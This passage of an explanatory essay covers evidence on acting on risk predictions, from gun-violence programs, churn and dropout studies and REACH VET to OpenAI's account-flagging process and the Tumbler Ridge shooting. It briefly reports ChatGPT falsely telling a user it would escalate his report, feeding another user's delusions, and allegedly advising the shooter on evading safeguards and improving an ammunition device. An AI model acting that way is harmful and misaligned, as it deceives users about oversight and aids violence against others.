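For participants as a whole, then, the main result was null. The 65% fall in arrests for shootings and homicides would have been significant if it had been the only test (p = .045), but it was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The numbers were also small, with about 33 such arrests in the group without an offer and about 15 that the program seems to have prevented. The researchers had planned to combine these arrests with those for other violence, but separated them after seeing how high the men's risk was. Their reason was sensible, but the change is another reason to be cautious about this result.

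The results for men referred by outreach workers are stronger. After correction, the declines in the main index and in arrests for shootings and homicides are significant at the 5% threshold. The decline in being shot or killed is significant only at the 10% threshold, although UChicago Crime Lab's *READI Chicago* (2023), a summary for policymakers, simply describes it as statistically significant.

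The correction for the separate outcomes was also fairly lenient, because it covered only the three outcomes within each referral route, not all nine combinations of route and outcome. The simplest correction for nine tests would raise the p-value for the outreach group's arrests from .03 to about .08. The original plan also described the comparisons between groups as exploratory. But the researchers had chosen the groups in advance, and the difference in the main index between the three routes was significant (p = .03). The benefit to the outreach group is probably real, but a second trial should check it before anyone builds a large program around it.

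The trial showed very little about the program's effect on men chosen by the algorithm. So few of them joined that the estimates for participants are extremely imprecise and are consistent with either a large benefit or a large harm.

Bhatt and colleagues could not fully explain why the outreach group did better. Men referred through outreach were more likely to join, but those who joined did not consistently work more hours than algorithm-selected men with similar predicted risk. The benefits appeared mainly among the outreach referrals whom the algorithm rated as higher risk, so the two methods of choosing people may work better together than separately. If so, choosing people by how likely they are to respond could matter as much as choosing them by risk.

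The program cost about $52,000 per participant. Bhatt and colleagues estimated that it saved society between $182,000 and $916,000 per participant in costs from crime, roughly 3.5 to 18 times what it cost, and the savings were statistically significant (p = .03 or lower). However, this estimate is not independent evidence that the program worked, because most of the savings come from the fall in arrests for shootings and homicides. The calculation weights those arrests heavily because the crimes do so much damage. Even with this uncertainty, a city might reasonably fund such a program, given what a shooting costs and how few alternatives have better evidence.

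In March 2020, the pandemic ended the trial's recruitment about 540 men short of the target and suspended the jobs for several months. Outreach workers also tried to help some of the men who had not been offered the program, which would have made it look less effective than it was.

### Programs that faded or had mixed results

Baltimore had tried focused deterrence twice before. In 1998 it started a program in the Park Heights neighborhood, and violence seemed to fall at first. According to Kapustin and colleagues, political infighting and obstruction by some of the agencies involved then ended the program. The city tried again in the Western district in 2014 and 2015, and early results were again promising. But senior managers left, nobody was clearly accountable, and there were too few services to offer. The effort ended amid the unrest that followed the death of Freddie Gray, a Black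 man fatally injured in police custody.

The later success is more interesting because these failures used the same basic strategy in the same city, and the second was in the same district. The failures also show why early declines are poor evidence, since an evaluator who looked only at the first few months of each program might have recommended all three.

Violence interruption, the approach of the organization Cure Violence, uses outreach workers instead of police. They look for disputes that could lead to a shooting, especially just after someone has been shot, and try to calm the people involved and help them back down without losing face. They also refer people to services. Bhatt and colleagues cite a review that called the evidence mixed. The program is hard to evaluate partly because it serves whole neighborhoods, and it is hard to find others similar enough for a fair comparison.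 The mixed evidence could therefore mean that the approach works only in some places, or that many of the studies could not show whether it worked.

### What makes a response credible?

No study has varied the parts of these programs one at a time, so any account of why some succeeded is partly guesswork. The programs with better results shared several features, and interviews with participants help explain why those features might matter.

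A warning needs a messenger the person will listen to. All of the Baltimore interviewees distrusted the police. One said that an older man from his neighborhood had told him the visitors were there to keep him safe, and "because it was him saying it, I actually listened." Grewal, Kang and colleagues found similar distrust in READI when they interviewed 99 current and former participants for *Why Might READI Chicago Work to Reduce Gun Violence?* (2025). Many had been deeply suspicious of anyone outside their immediate circle. Outreach workers sometimes spent months persuading a man to join. Still, the Sacramento and Melbourne trials had promising results with police visitors, so a community messenger may help without being essential.

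The help also has to be worth accepting. READI offered a wage that started immediately, and participants told the researchers that they first came for the pay and stayed for the therapy and the staff. About half of those who joined were still coming to work after a year. Keeping them involved took much more than a referral. Outreach workers were meant to focus on recruitment, but within weeks they were spending much of their time settling fights and helping participants with homelessness, arrests and family trouble.

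A program that threatens punishment has to carry out its threat. During the Baltimore program, police made about one arrest for every 10 serious violent crimes reported in the Western district, when they would otherwise have made about one for every 13. A person on the street would hardly notice that change, which is one argument for telling people about it directly. But people would soon stop taking the warning seriously if nothing happened to those who ignored it. Police arrested members of the first group within about two months of warning them, and interviewees knew people who had gone to prison.

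A program also has to last long enough for people to believe in it. Braga and colleagues found in their 2026 review that many cities still struggle to deliver focused deterrence as designed and to keep it going. Before its third attempt, Baltimore signed contracts with the two nonprofits, set up a unit of 30 detectives, and recruited clergy and local activists to deliver the message. Its mayor had campaigned on the strategy.

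## Why can an accurate prediction change nothing?

Staff with an accurate prediction know who is likely to be involved in harm, but they may have no way to prevent it. Risk is the chance of harm if nobody does anything, and responsiveness is how much a given response lowers that chance. People at similar risk can differ in responsiveness. They seem to have done so in READI Chicago, where men referred through outreach and men selected by an algorithm faced about the same danger, but only the first group clearly benefited. Schools, phone companies, colleges and veterans' hospitals have had the same problem, and some of their studies are much larger than those on gun violence.

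### Risk and responsiveness

For any group of people, the benefit of a response depends on both quantities:

> **harms averted per person treated = risk × share of that risk the response removes**

Suppose a program has 100 places and could fill them from either of two groups.

| | Risk with no response | Effect of the response | Risk after the response | Harms averted per 100 people treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
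| Group A | 10% | Cuts risk by a tenth | 9% | 1 |
| Group B | 4% | Cuts risk by half | 2% | 2 |

A list ranked by risk would give every place to someone in group A and avert half as many harms. To make up the difference, better prediction would have to find people whose risk was 20% instead of 10%, assuming they responded just as weakly. A response that cut group A's risk by a fifth would also make up the difference.

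Organizations tend to rank people by risk because they can estimate it from past records of people they left alone. Responsiveness is a treatment effect, which is harder to estimate because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the response. Researchers usually need a randomized trial, where they can estimate the effect separately for different kinds of people.

Two people can also have the same score for different reasons. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, give the example of two students who are both likely to drop out of school. Tutoring might help the one who is failing classes, but it would make little difference for the one who is about to move to another city.

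High-risk people do not always benefit less, and among READI's outreach referrals they seem to have benefited most. An organization that has never tested its response therefore can't tell whether ranking by risk is a good rule.

### Experiments that compared the two ways of choosing people

Companies try to predict which customers are about to leave so they can send those customers an offer. *In Pursuit of Enhanced Customer Retention Management* (Ascarza, Neslin and colleagues, 2017) argued that researchers had put far too much effort into these predictions and too little into deciding whom to approach, when and with what offer.

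In *Retention Futility* (2018), marketing researcher Eva Ascarza used two field experiments to test the usual approach of targeting the customers most likely to leave. A North American membership organization added a gift to some of its renewal messages, and a Middle Eastern phone company texted some customers an offer of extra credit. Ascarza estimated which kinds of customer responded, then calculated the effect of different rules for choosing recipients. Choosing the most responsive customers instead of the riskiest would have lowered the share who left by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points, according to the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O’Dell Award for “Retention Futility”*. In some cases, sending the offer to the riskiest customers made more of them leave. These figures are projections from randomized experiments, not results of separate campaigns.

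A response can backfire even when it is meant to save people money. In another experiment, described by Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher in *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations* (2016), a phone company advised some customers to switch to plans that would cost them less. Over the next three months, 10% of those customers left, compared with 6% of those who got no advice. The study covered 65,000 people in South America, according to Columbia Business School's *Some Customers Are Best Left Alone*, and the losses were heaviest among customers with erratic or falling use and large extra charges. The researchers suggest that the advice drew attention to past spending and made people more willing to switch, including to a competitor.

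In the third example, *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) analyzed two randomized trials at the City University of New York, with more than 53,000 students in all. The university texted and emailed some students to remind them to renew their applications for federal financial aid. The reminders raised the share who applied by the priority deadline from 37% to 43% in 2017, and from 38% to 50% in 2018.

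The researchers then asked whom the university should remind if it could not remind everyone. The best rule started with students who had a middling chance of applying and ended with those who had a low chance. Starting with the students least likely to apply on their own, an obvious choice, did very poorly. In 2017, reminding half the students in the best order would have produced about 75% of the benefit of reminding them all, compared with about 50% for a random half.

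The researchers' simplest model helps explain why. It assumes that a reminder multiplies every student's odds of applying by the same number. If that number were 1.5, a student with a 10% chance of applying would rise to about 14%, one with a 50% chance to 60%, and one with a 90% chance to about 93%. A text message can prompt someone who was already close to applying, but it does little about whatever makes a student very unlikely to apply. The pattern could differ for a stronger response or for a problem other than paperwork.

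### A dropout warning system that ranked students well

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran software that estimated each middle school student's chance of finishing high school on time. It used more than 40 factors, including test scores, family income and school size. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) checked its predictions for about 215,000 students in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*. Nearly 97% of students labeled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labeled moderate risk and fewer than 70% of those labeled high risk.

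To find out whether the labels helped, the researchers used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just above and just below a cutoff. The software labeled students high risk if their estimated chance of graduating, plus a small margin for error, was below 78.5%. Students at 78.4% are very similar to students at 78.6%, so if their graduation rates differ, the label is probably the reason. The high-risk label raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from a fall of 2.0 points to a rise of 11.6. Only 1,888 students were close enough to the cutoff to be included.

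This does not prove that the system failed. A gain of five points would be large, roughly the difference in graduation rates between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th. The method also does not measure the effect on students far below the cutoff, who were at the greatest risk. Like the evaluation of Chicago's list, it measured the effect of being labeled, regardless of how staff responded.

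In most cases, nobody knows what schools did with the scores. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the state gave schools no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores and did not systematically record what they did. The department advised schools to attend to high-risk students first and provided some training. Using the system was voluntary, and about two-thirds of districts logged on regularly. Perdomo and colleagues suggest that schools may have lacked the guidance and resources to turn a score into useful help, though they could not test this.

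Trials of similar systems have also had modest results. One trial randomly assigned about half of 73 Midwestern schools to adopt a warning system. After a year, chronic absence had fallen slightly, but Perdomo and colleagues report no change in suspensions or the share of students with low grade averages. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) reports that the system also reduced course failures. The schools had considerable trouble putting the system into practice.

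Perdomo and colleagues doubt that Wisconsin needed individual scores. Its schools are so unequal that information about a student's school and district predicts dropout almost as well without the student's own record as with it. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. The researchers argue that directing help to the schools with the worst prospects would reach students at least as suitable for it as those the software picked. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that this would be "a much more actionable way" to raise graduation rates. It also suggests specific steps, such as giving those schools more money or training.

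The argument depends on the inequality in Wisconsin, and the researchers warn against applying it to very different places. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) cites a mathematical model in which choosing individuals works better than choosing whole groups only when inequality between the groups is low and the budget is large. Accurate individual predictions are worth less when a cruder method would already get help to most of the right people.

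### Suicide prevention with outreach attached

The US Veterans Health Administration has paired its predictions of suicide risk with a response from the start. Since 2017, its REACH VET program has used software each month to flag the 0.1% of patients at each facility with the highest estimated risk. That was about 6,800 people a month in 2021, according to *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*. The program has a coordinator at each of 140 sites, as *Learning health systems* describes. The coordinator alerts the patient's clinician, who reviews the treatment and contacts the patient to offer more support, such as a plan for what to do in a suicidal crisis.

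*Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) found that staff tried to contact only 43% of flagged patients in March 2017, but 86% in December 2018. The share they reached was lower, rising from 32% to 61%.

Measuring the effect was difficult because the software often flags people during a crisis, and many improve afterwards whatever anyone does. McCarthy and colleagues used a triple-differences design with 173,313 patients, which works like this:

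1. They measured how flagged patients changed between the six months before the flag and the six months after. The share with a documented suicide attempt fell by 10 percentage points.
2. They subtracted the change among patients just below the threshold, which was a fall of 4 points. That left a difference of 6 points.
3. They ran the software on records from 2014 and 2015, before the program existed, and made the same comparison. The difference then was 4 points, so the program was associated with an extra fall of about 2 points.

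Adjusting for age and sex raised that estimate to 5 points. That is a surprisingly big change for groups that were fairly similar in both, so the exact size of the effect is doubtful. Small differences in the groups' earlier trends also remained. Clinicians who watch patients more closely may record more of their suicide attempts, which would make the program look worse than it was. The program probably did change patients' care, since flagged patients also received more new safety plans and had fewer psychiatric admissions.

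There is no sign yet that REACH VET reduced deaths. *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk* (Dent, Cooper and McCarthy, 2025) extended the analysis to 266,246 observations and followed patients for up to two years. The estimated suicide rate over two years was 8% lower with the program, but the interval ran from 32% lower to 24% higher. Over one year, the estimated rate was 25% higher with the program, which could also have been due to chance. Detecting a 10% difference over one year would require about 1.4 million patients.

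Suicide attempts are a proxy outcome here. Researchers measure them in place of suicide deaths, which matter more but are rarer. A response can affect attempts and deaths differently. Dent and colleagues note that people who die by suicide tend to be older, are more often men, and use more lethal methods than people who survive an attempt. The program may therefore do less for the patients most likely to die.

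Even a perfect response would have had a limited effect on total deaths, because the share flagged in the chain formula was tiny. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET suicide prediction* (2025) reports that the model failed to flag 98.1% of the patients who died by suicide. Better prediction would help here, provided there were enough staff to treat the additional people flagged.

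### What medicine requires before screening

Doctors faced a version of this problem long before machine learning. A screening test looks for disease in people who feel well, so it is a kind of risk flag. *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease* (Wilson and Jungner, 1968), a report for the World Health Organization, set out ten principles for deciding when such tests are worthwhile. In the list given by Health Knowledge, a public health learning resource, the disease must be an important problem and have an accepted treatment. The version in Primary Care Notebook's *Wilson criteria for screening* adds that treatment should work better if it starts early.

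If there is no treatment, a true positive result gives patients bad news sooner, while false positives cause needless worry and further tests. If treatment works just as well once symptoms appear, doctors can test only the people who have them.

The Chicago pilot would have failed the treatment requirement however accurate its model was. REACH VET would have done better, because safety planning and closer follow-up were already part of suicide care. Unlike patients, who can usually refuse a screening test, people on a police list or the owners of a flagged account may not know that anyone has assessed them. This is a reason to apply the treatment requirement more strictly outside medicine.

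### Six ways a flag can fail

The cases so far include several separate failures, and most of them would remain if the prediction became more accurate.

| How the flag fails | Example |
|---|---|
| It names no action | Wisconsin schools received scores without set instructions for acting on them |
| It comes too late | Reminders had less effect on New York students who were no longer enrolled |
| Nobody owns it | Chicago commanders were supposed to answer for the list, but nobody mentioned it in 33 of 48 presentations |
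| There are more flags than staff can handle | REACH VET staff tried to contact only 43% of flagged patients in March 2017 |
| Staff already know the person | More than half of the patients in the 2021 REACH VET study already had a recent safety plan |
| The response does harm | A phone company's advice raised departures from 6% to 10% |

The capacity example is ambiguous because staff were also still learning a new system. The program had limited its workload in advance by flagging a fixed share of patients. Wisconsin put about 11% of students in its high-risk group, or roughly 7,000 in each grade. An organization can shorten its list to match what its staff can handle, but it will then miss more of the people it is looking for. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023) treats this as a choice between spending money on better predictions and spending it on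 helping more people.

Waiting can make a prediction more accurate, but it leaves less time to act. Evidence accumulates as a student misses more classes or an account's owner sends more messages. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (2025) models this trade-off and finds that further observation improves individual predictions but does not necessarily improve the choice of whom to help.

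Software also tends to flag people whom staff already know, as it did in Chicago, because it learns from records and those people have the longest ones. Such a flag can still be a useful prompt to review someone's case, but it shouldn't be counted as a discovery.

Unlike the other failures, a harmful response does more damage when staff carry it out carefully. The phone company would have kept more customers if its staff had ignored the list.

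### When is a prediction worth having?

Wang and colleagues define predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict a person's future and making decisions about that person based on the prediction. They would put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to use it. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, chose eight consequential systems, and found at least partial evidence of the same seven flaws in every one. One flaw is the gap between predicting an outcome and changing it. Others include using arrests as a stand-in for crime, training software on data from people unlike those it will be used on, and leaving people with no practical way to appeal.

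Their February 2023 draft called these systems "presumptively illegitimate". The abstract of the 2024 version instead says that the problems cause predictive optimization "to fail on its own terms". The definition would cover software that predicts that a chatbot user will attack someone, but not software that recognizes a fraud already in progress, because recognizing fraud is a judgment about present conduct.

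One of their objections is that prediction can narrow the choice of response. A forecast of who will miss a court date fits naturally with jailing those people until trial, so officials may never explore other ways of getting them to court. A company that can ban an account within seconds could likewise overlook other responses to misuse.

The main opposing argument is that some decisions need only a prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a person deciding whether to take an umbrella, who needs a weather forecast but no study of what umbrellas do. Wang and colleagues discuss this example and reply that they found no real policy problem like it. They are probably right that few decisions are this simple, but a response can be worth using even if it doesn't work equally well for everyone. The New York reminders worked on average in both years, so the university could reasonably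 send them to every student without estimating how each would respond.

A cheap, effective and harmless response can justify acting on quite weak flags, but an expensive one needs much better targeting. If a response halves a 1% risk, staff must treat 200 people to avert one harm. At $10 a person, each harm averted costs $2,000. At READI's cost of about $52,000 a person, it costs about $10.4 million.

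Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, make the strongest economic case for prediction. They estimated the social return on algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education, and found that every one was a "free lunch" that produced large benefits at no net cost to the government. This finding is hard to reconcile with the claim that such systems generally fail. But Ludwig and colleagues call for more development and careful evaluation, and do not conclude that governments should necessarily expand these programs. Their recommendation is close to what Wang and colleagues want from developers, although the two groups disagree about how hopeful to be.

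Wang and colleagues doubt that anyone can predict individual lives accurately, but in the Wisconsin study, the state's software ranked students well. The study gives more support to their objection about intervention, because it found no clear evidence that a decade of good rankings raised graduation rates.

Flags can also be useful before a response exists. Operation Ceasefire grew out of a study of who was involved in Boston's killings. A list of high-risk people also makes a trial more practical, because harm is more common among them, so researchers need fewer participants to detect a change. Once there is trial data, risk scores can help decide who should get the response. In the student aid study, Athey and colleagues targeted students better by combining the trial data with predictions of who would apply than by using a more flexible method that estimated responsiveness directly, because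 those estimates were noisy.

All of these uses require someone to study the flagged people or test a response on them. An organization that collects flags for these purposes should also decide who else may see them, so they do not spread the way Chicago's scores did.

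## What do AI providers do now when they flag an account?

When OpenAI finds that someone has used ChatGPT to plan violence, it usually bans the account, and only a few cases reach the police. In June 2025, it banned the account of a user in British Columbia without referring the case to the police. Eight months later, the user killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge. Companies normally keep the details of how they handle such cases private, but a letter to the Canadian government, press reports and dozens of lawsuits have since revealed much of what happened at each step.

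### How OpenAI handles a flag

OpenAI described its process in April 2026. For suspected violence, it works like this:

1. Software scans what users write and do. The tools include classifiers, which sort text into categories, and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known material.
2. A trained reviewer reads the flagged material, the conversation around it and any pattern in the user's earlier behavior. Software can pick up an alarming phrase without grasping what the user meant by it.
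3. The reviewer dismisses the flag, gives it a low priority, finds that the user broke the rules, or escalates the case.
4. If the offense warrants a ban, OpenAI tries to cut off access immediately. It may also close the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones.
5. A small share of cases go to a deeper investigation, where staff use structured criteria to judge the risk of real-world harm. Mental health and behavioral experts help with the difficult ones. If staff find an imminent and credible risk to other people, they notify the police.
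6. A banned user can appeal, and OpenAI reviews the decision.

OpenAI applies a much stricter standard for calling the police than for banning someone. Staff need to find a serious breach of the usage policies to ban a user. These policies prohibit threats, weapons development and attempts to get around safeguards, among other things. Staff need evidence that someone other than the user is in imminent danger before they call the police. Many accounts presumably are alarming enough to ban but contain no clear sign that an attack is near. In those cases, OpenAI's only response is to end the user's access to ChatGPT. OpenAI says that most of its enforcement, including bans for violence, stays between the company and the user.

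A ban might still reduce harm by taking away a tool the person was using to plan it, or by showing them that somebody had noticed. But it also stops the company from seeing what the person does next, unless staff can recognize them in another account.

OpenAI handles suicide and self-harm cases differently. ChatGPT shows users crisis resources, and in rare cases OpenAI notifies the parents of a teenager who seems to be in acute distress. In *Helping people when they need it most*, an earlier account of its process, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

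The process's catches also depend on which problems the company has decided to look for. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reported that in early 2025 OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, influence campaigns and child exploitation, but not for signs of distress or self-harm.

That spring a ChatGPT user named Allan Brooks spent nearly a month in conversations that fed his belief that the fate of the world was in his hands. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, reviewed more than a million words of the transcripts and found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages, though this does not show that OpenAI was running those tools on the conversation at the time. When Brooks asked to report what had happened, ChatGPT said it would escalate the conversation for review inside the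 company. Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, calls this a false promise. Brooks was skeptical, but another user might have believed that someone at OpenAI would read the conversation and made no further attempt to report it.

Users can also report harmful material through a form. Researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested this in September 2025 by posing as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and reporting the 20 most harmful answers they had received from ChatGPT. OpenAI did not respond to 19 of the reports, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. The test is only weak evidence about how OpenAI treats flagged accounts, because it concerned the chatbot's answers rather than dangerous users, and because a company can act on a report without replying to it.

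### How many people read the flagged chats?

In an earlier account, OpenAI said that "a small team" reviewed conversations in which users seemed to be planning to hurt others. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that searches millions of messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing ones.

A small shortage of reviewers can cause long delays. Suppose software sends reviewers 1,000 flags a day and they can read 900 (these numbers are invented). After 30 days, 3,000 flags are waiting, and a new one waits more than three days if reviewers take them in order. After a year, the wait is about 40 days. Reviewers would then read a flag about an attack planned for the following week only after the planned date, even if the software had raised it within seconds.

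Reviewers can shorten the wait for the most serious flags by reading them first, but they have to rely on software to rank the flags by severity. If the software ranks them poorly, a dangerous conversation that looks mild can wait for weeks behind harmless ones that look alarming. In an overloaded queue, giving a flag low priority may have the same effect as dismissing it.

OpenAI can evidently find people to read chats for other purposes. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) uses leaked documents to show that people read users' prompts to improve the company's models, and that some of those prompts contain sensitive personal information. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) describes the reported scale of this work. OpenAI could not simply move these contractors to safety review, because deciding whether a stranger is about to shoot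 someone takes more training than rating a chatbot's answers. Still, the comparison suggests that the size of the safety team is partly a choice about spending. A bigger team would also mean more strangers reading private conversations, most of which are harmless.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated tools flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar. She had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarizes reporting by the Wall Street Journal. Human reviewers then had to decide whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI's vice president of global policy later wrote to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, that the company had found a violation and shut the account down (O'Leary,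 2026). It did not refer the case to the police because staff "did not identify credible and imminent planning" in what they could see at the time.

The decision was not unanimous. The Decoder reports that about a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police, and that management decided against it. OpenAI's threshold for alerting police was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. People suing OpenAI allege that two of the employees who reviewed the account believed Van Rootselaar posed a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). The government of British Columbia also alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected a recommendation from their staff, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

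Van Rootselaar then opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who return, but it did not connect the new account to her.

On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home, then went to the local secondary school, killed five students and an educational assistant, and shot herself (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). Six of the eight people she killed were children. Bloomberg Law counted about 25 others injured.

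OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), Canada's national police force, after the attack. After officials released Van Rootselaar's name, OpenAI staff found the second account and reported it to the police too. Solomon called the failure to report her "very disturbing" and summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa for a meeting on February 24.

In her letter two days later, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had revised its criteria with help from mental health, behavioral and law enforcement experts. She said staff could now refer a case even if the user had not discussed a target, a method and a time, and that under these rules the company would have reported the account it banned in June. She also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular checks on how sensitive the automated tools are to violence. OpenAI's chief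 executive, Sam Altman, later wrote to the community that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

O'Leary wrote that the work with experts had begun "several months ago", so OpenAI may have loosened its criteria for reporting accounts before the attack. If it did, it would have reported a new account like Van Rootselaar's from then on, but it had already closed her case. O'Leary did not mention any review of older cases. When a company lowers its threshold, it could review at least the earlier decisions that its own staff had disagreed about.

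### What did the police already know?

Local police knew that Van Rootselaar was unstable. TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026) reports that officers had been to her family's home after she started a fire while under the influence of drugs. Gadget Review's *Did OpenAI Staff Know About Mass Shooter’s Plans?* reports that police had also once seized firearms from her over concerns about her mental health, that she had been hospitalized under British Columbia's Mental Health Act, and that one of the guns used in the attack was untraced. Gadget Review is a consumer technology site and not a strong source for a criminal case.

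There were other signs online. TechCrunch reports that she had posted about guns on Reddit and had apparently used Roblox, a platform popular with children, to make a game that simulated a mass shooting in a mall. Documents that news organizations fought to make public describe her as "obsessed" with guns, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge documents reveal school shooter was ‘obsessed’ with guns*.

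The police knew about the fire, Roblox hosted the game and OpenAI had the chats, so each had part of the relevant information. This information is easy to combine after an attack, when people know whose name to search for.

Whether anyone could have stopped her depends heavily on how she obtained the guns, which the public still does not know. In September 2026, the head of the RCMP was withholding information about the guns because the investigation was still active (Bronskill, 2026, *RCMP boss Duheme says it's still too soon to release details*).

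### What have the lawsuits established?

No court has yet ruled on whether OpenAI was at fault. The plaintiffs include survivors, witnesses, victims' families, the local school district and the province. Plaintiffs filed thirty of the cases in one week, and British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*). The province sued later in September. Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to share the chat history with the government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

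By November there were 41 lawsuits, and OpenAI asked a federal judge in California to dismiss them all. It argued that it had no duty to warn the police and that the US Constitution protects conversations with a chatbot as free speech. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, had compared ChatGPT's role for some users to a therapist's, because therapists in California must protect people their patients threaten. OpenAI replied that neither the company nor its chatbot is a licensed psychotherapist.

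In the most useful ruling so far, Judge Jaqueline Scott Corley ordered on December 3 that the chat logs be released on December 8, except for limited redactions and the conversations about weapons and explosives. OpenAI had tried to keep the logs sealed, citing the police investigation and Canadian privacy law, among other reasons. Corley noted that neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy.

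The logs should let outsiders judge whether OpenAI's reading of the first account was reasonable, and may also help settle a different accusation. In two articles in the autumn, Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar on getting around its own safeguards, and that it had called an ammunition device she made with a 3D printer "super cute" before suggesting improvements. The Canadian Press notes that the article about the device relies on unnamed sources. If the reports are accurate, an earlier safeguard failed too, because OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse requests that could help someone commit violence. It would also matter whether these exchanges took place before or after the ban.

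### Where did the chain break?

The two accounts went through very different histories, which the table sets side by side.

| Step | First account | Second account |
|---|---|---|
| Automated scan | Flagged it in June 2025 | O'Leary mentioned no flag |
| Human review | Found a violation | O'Leary mentioned no review |
| Ban | OpenAI closed it, but she returned | OpenAI did not know it was hers until after the attack |
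| Referral to police | After the attack | After the attack |

Detection and review worked on the first account. Software picked one user out of hundreds of millions, people read what she had written, and some were worried enough to argue about calling the police. Better prediction would have added little at this stage, because the disagreement was over what to do. Police commanders in Chicago faced a similar problem when they had a list of names but no plan for using it.

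Unlike the Chicago pilot, OpenAI carried out its response, but the ban did not keep her off the service. In the chain from flag to prevented harm, this is displacement, and the company could not see that it had happened. An OpenAI employee who looked up the case in January 2026 would have found a closed account and might reasonably have counted it as a success.

Detection then failed on the second account. Either her conversations there did not trigger the scan, or they did and nobody linked them to a person the company had already banned for violence. With that link, she would have been a strong candidate for a second look, because staff had nearly reported her to the police and she had then returned. Evading a ban doesn't by itself show that someone is planning an attack, since many people just want the service back.

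The last failure was OpenAI's deliberate decision to tell nobody outside the company. By OpenAI's account, staff followed the rule they had. The word "imminent" in that rule restricts referrals to people who seem about to act, which protects the privacy of the many users who vent or fantasize. It also excludes people who are months away from acting, although that is when a doctor, a relative or a police officer has the most time to help. Van Rootselaar attacked about eight months after the ban, so the judgment in June that no attack was imminent may even have been correct.

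### Would a call to the police have prevented the attack?

*B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026) reports the province's argument that one phone call to the RCMP could have prevented the killings. Nobody knows whether it would have, but the argument deserves to be taken seriously because the police could do things that OpenAI could not, such as visit her home, talk to her family and check for weapons. If they had seized guns from her before, they had already used the most relevant response once. Officers who knew about the fire might have read a report of violent chats as part of a worsening pattern, while a reviewer in California saw only the chats. They would also have had eight months to follow up.

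However, the police already had several reasons to worry about her, and whatever they did in response did not stop the attack. A report in June might have led to only one conversation at her front door. Officers probably could not have detained her for long over what she had typed, particularly if OpenAI itself saw no sign of an imminent plan. Taking guns from the house might not have removed an untraced weapon or kept her from getting another. If she formed her plans only later, the most important evidence may have been in the second account, which a report in June could not have included.

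A referral would probably have improved the odds of prevention, but the available facts don't show by how much. The programs that reduced shootings elsewhere went beyond passing on a name by sending someone the person might listen to, offering help and coming back. The lawsuits may not establish whether the RCMP in a small northern town could have done anything similar, because they concern what OpenAI should have done.

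The case is also a poor guide to a general rule, since it is famous only because of how it ended. OpenAI may have banned many similar accounts in 2025 whose owners hurt no one. Suppose one in 500 accounts like this one belonged to someone who would go on to kill eight people, and the police could prevent one in ten of those attacks. OpenAI would have to refer 625 accounts, on average, to save one life. If the share were one in 50, it would have to refer about 63. OpenAI is in the best position to estimate the actual share, since it can reread the accounts it banned for violence and try to find out what happened next.

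### When Anthropic called the police

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, reported two users to the police in late summer and autumn 2026. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes both cases, drawing on reports in the San Francisco Standard, Gizmodo and The Next Web.

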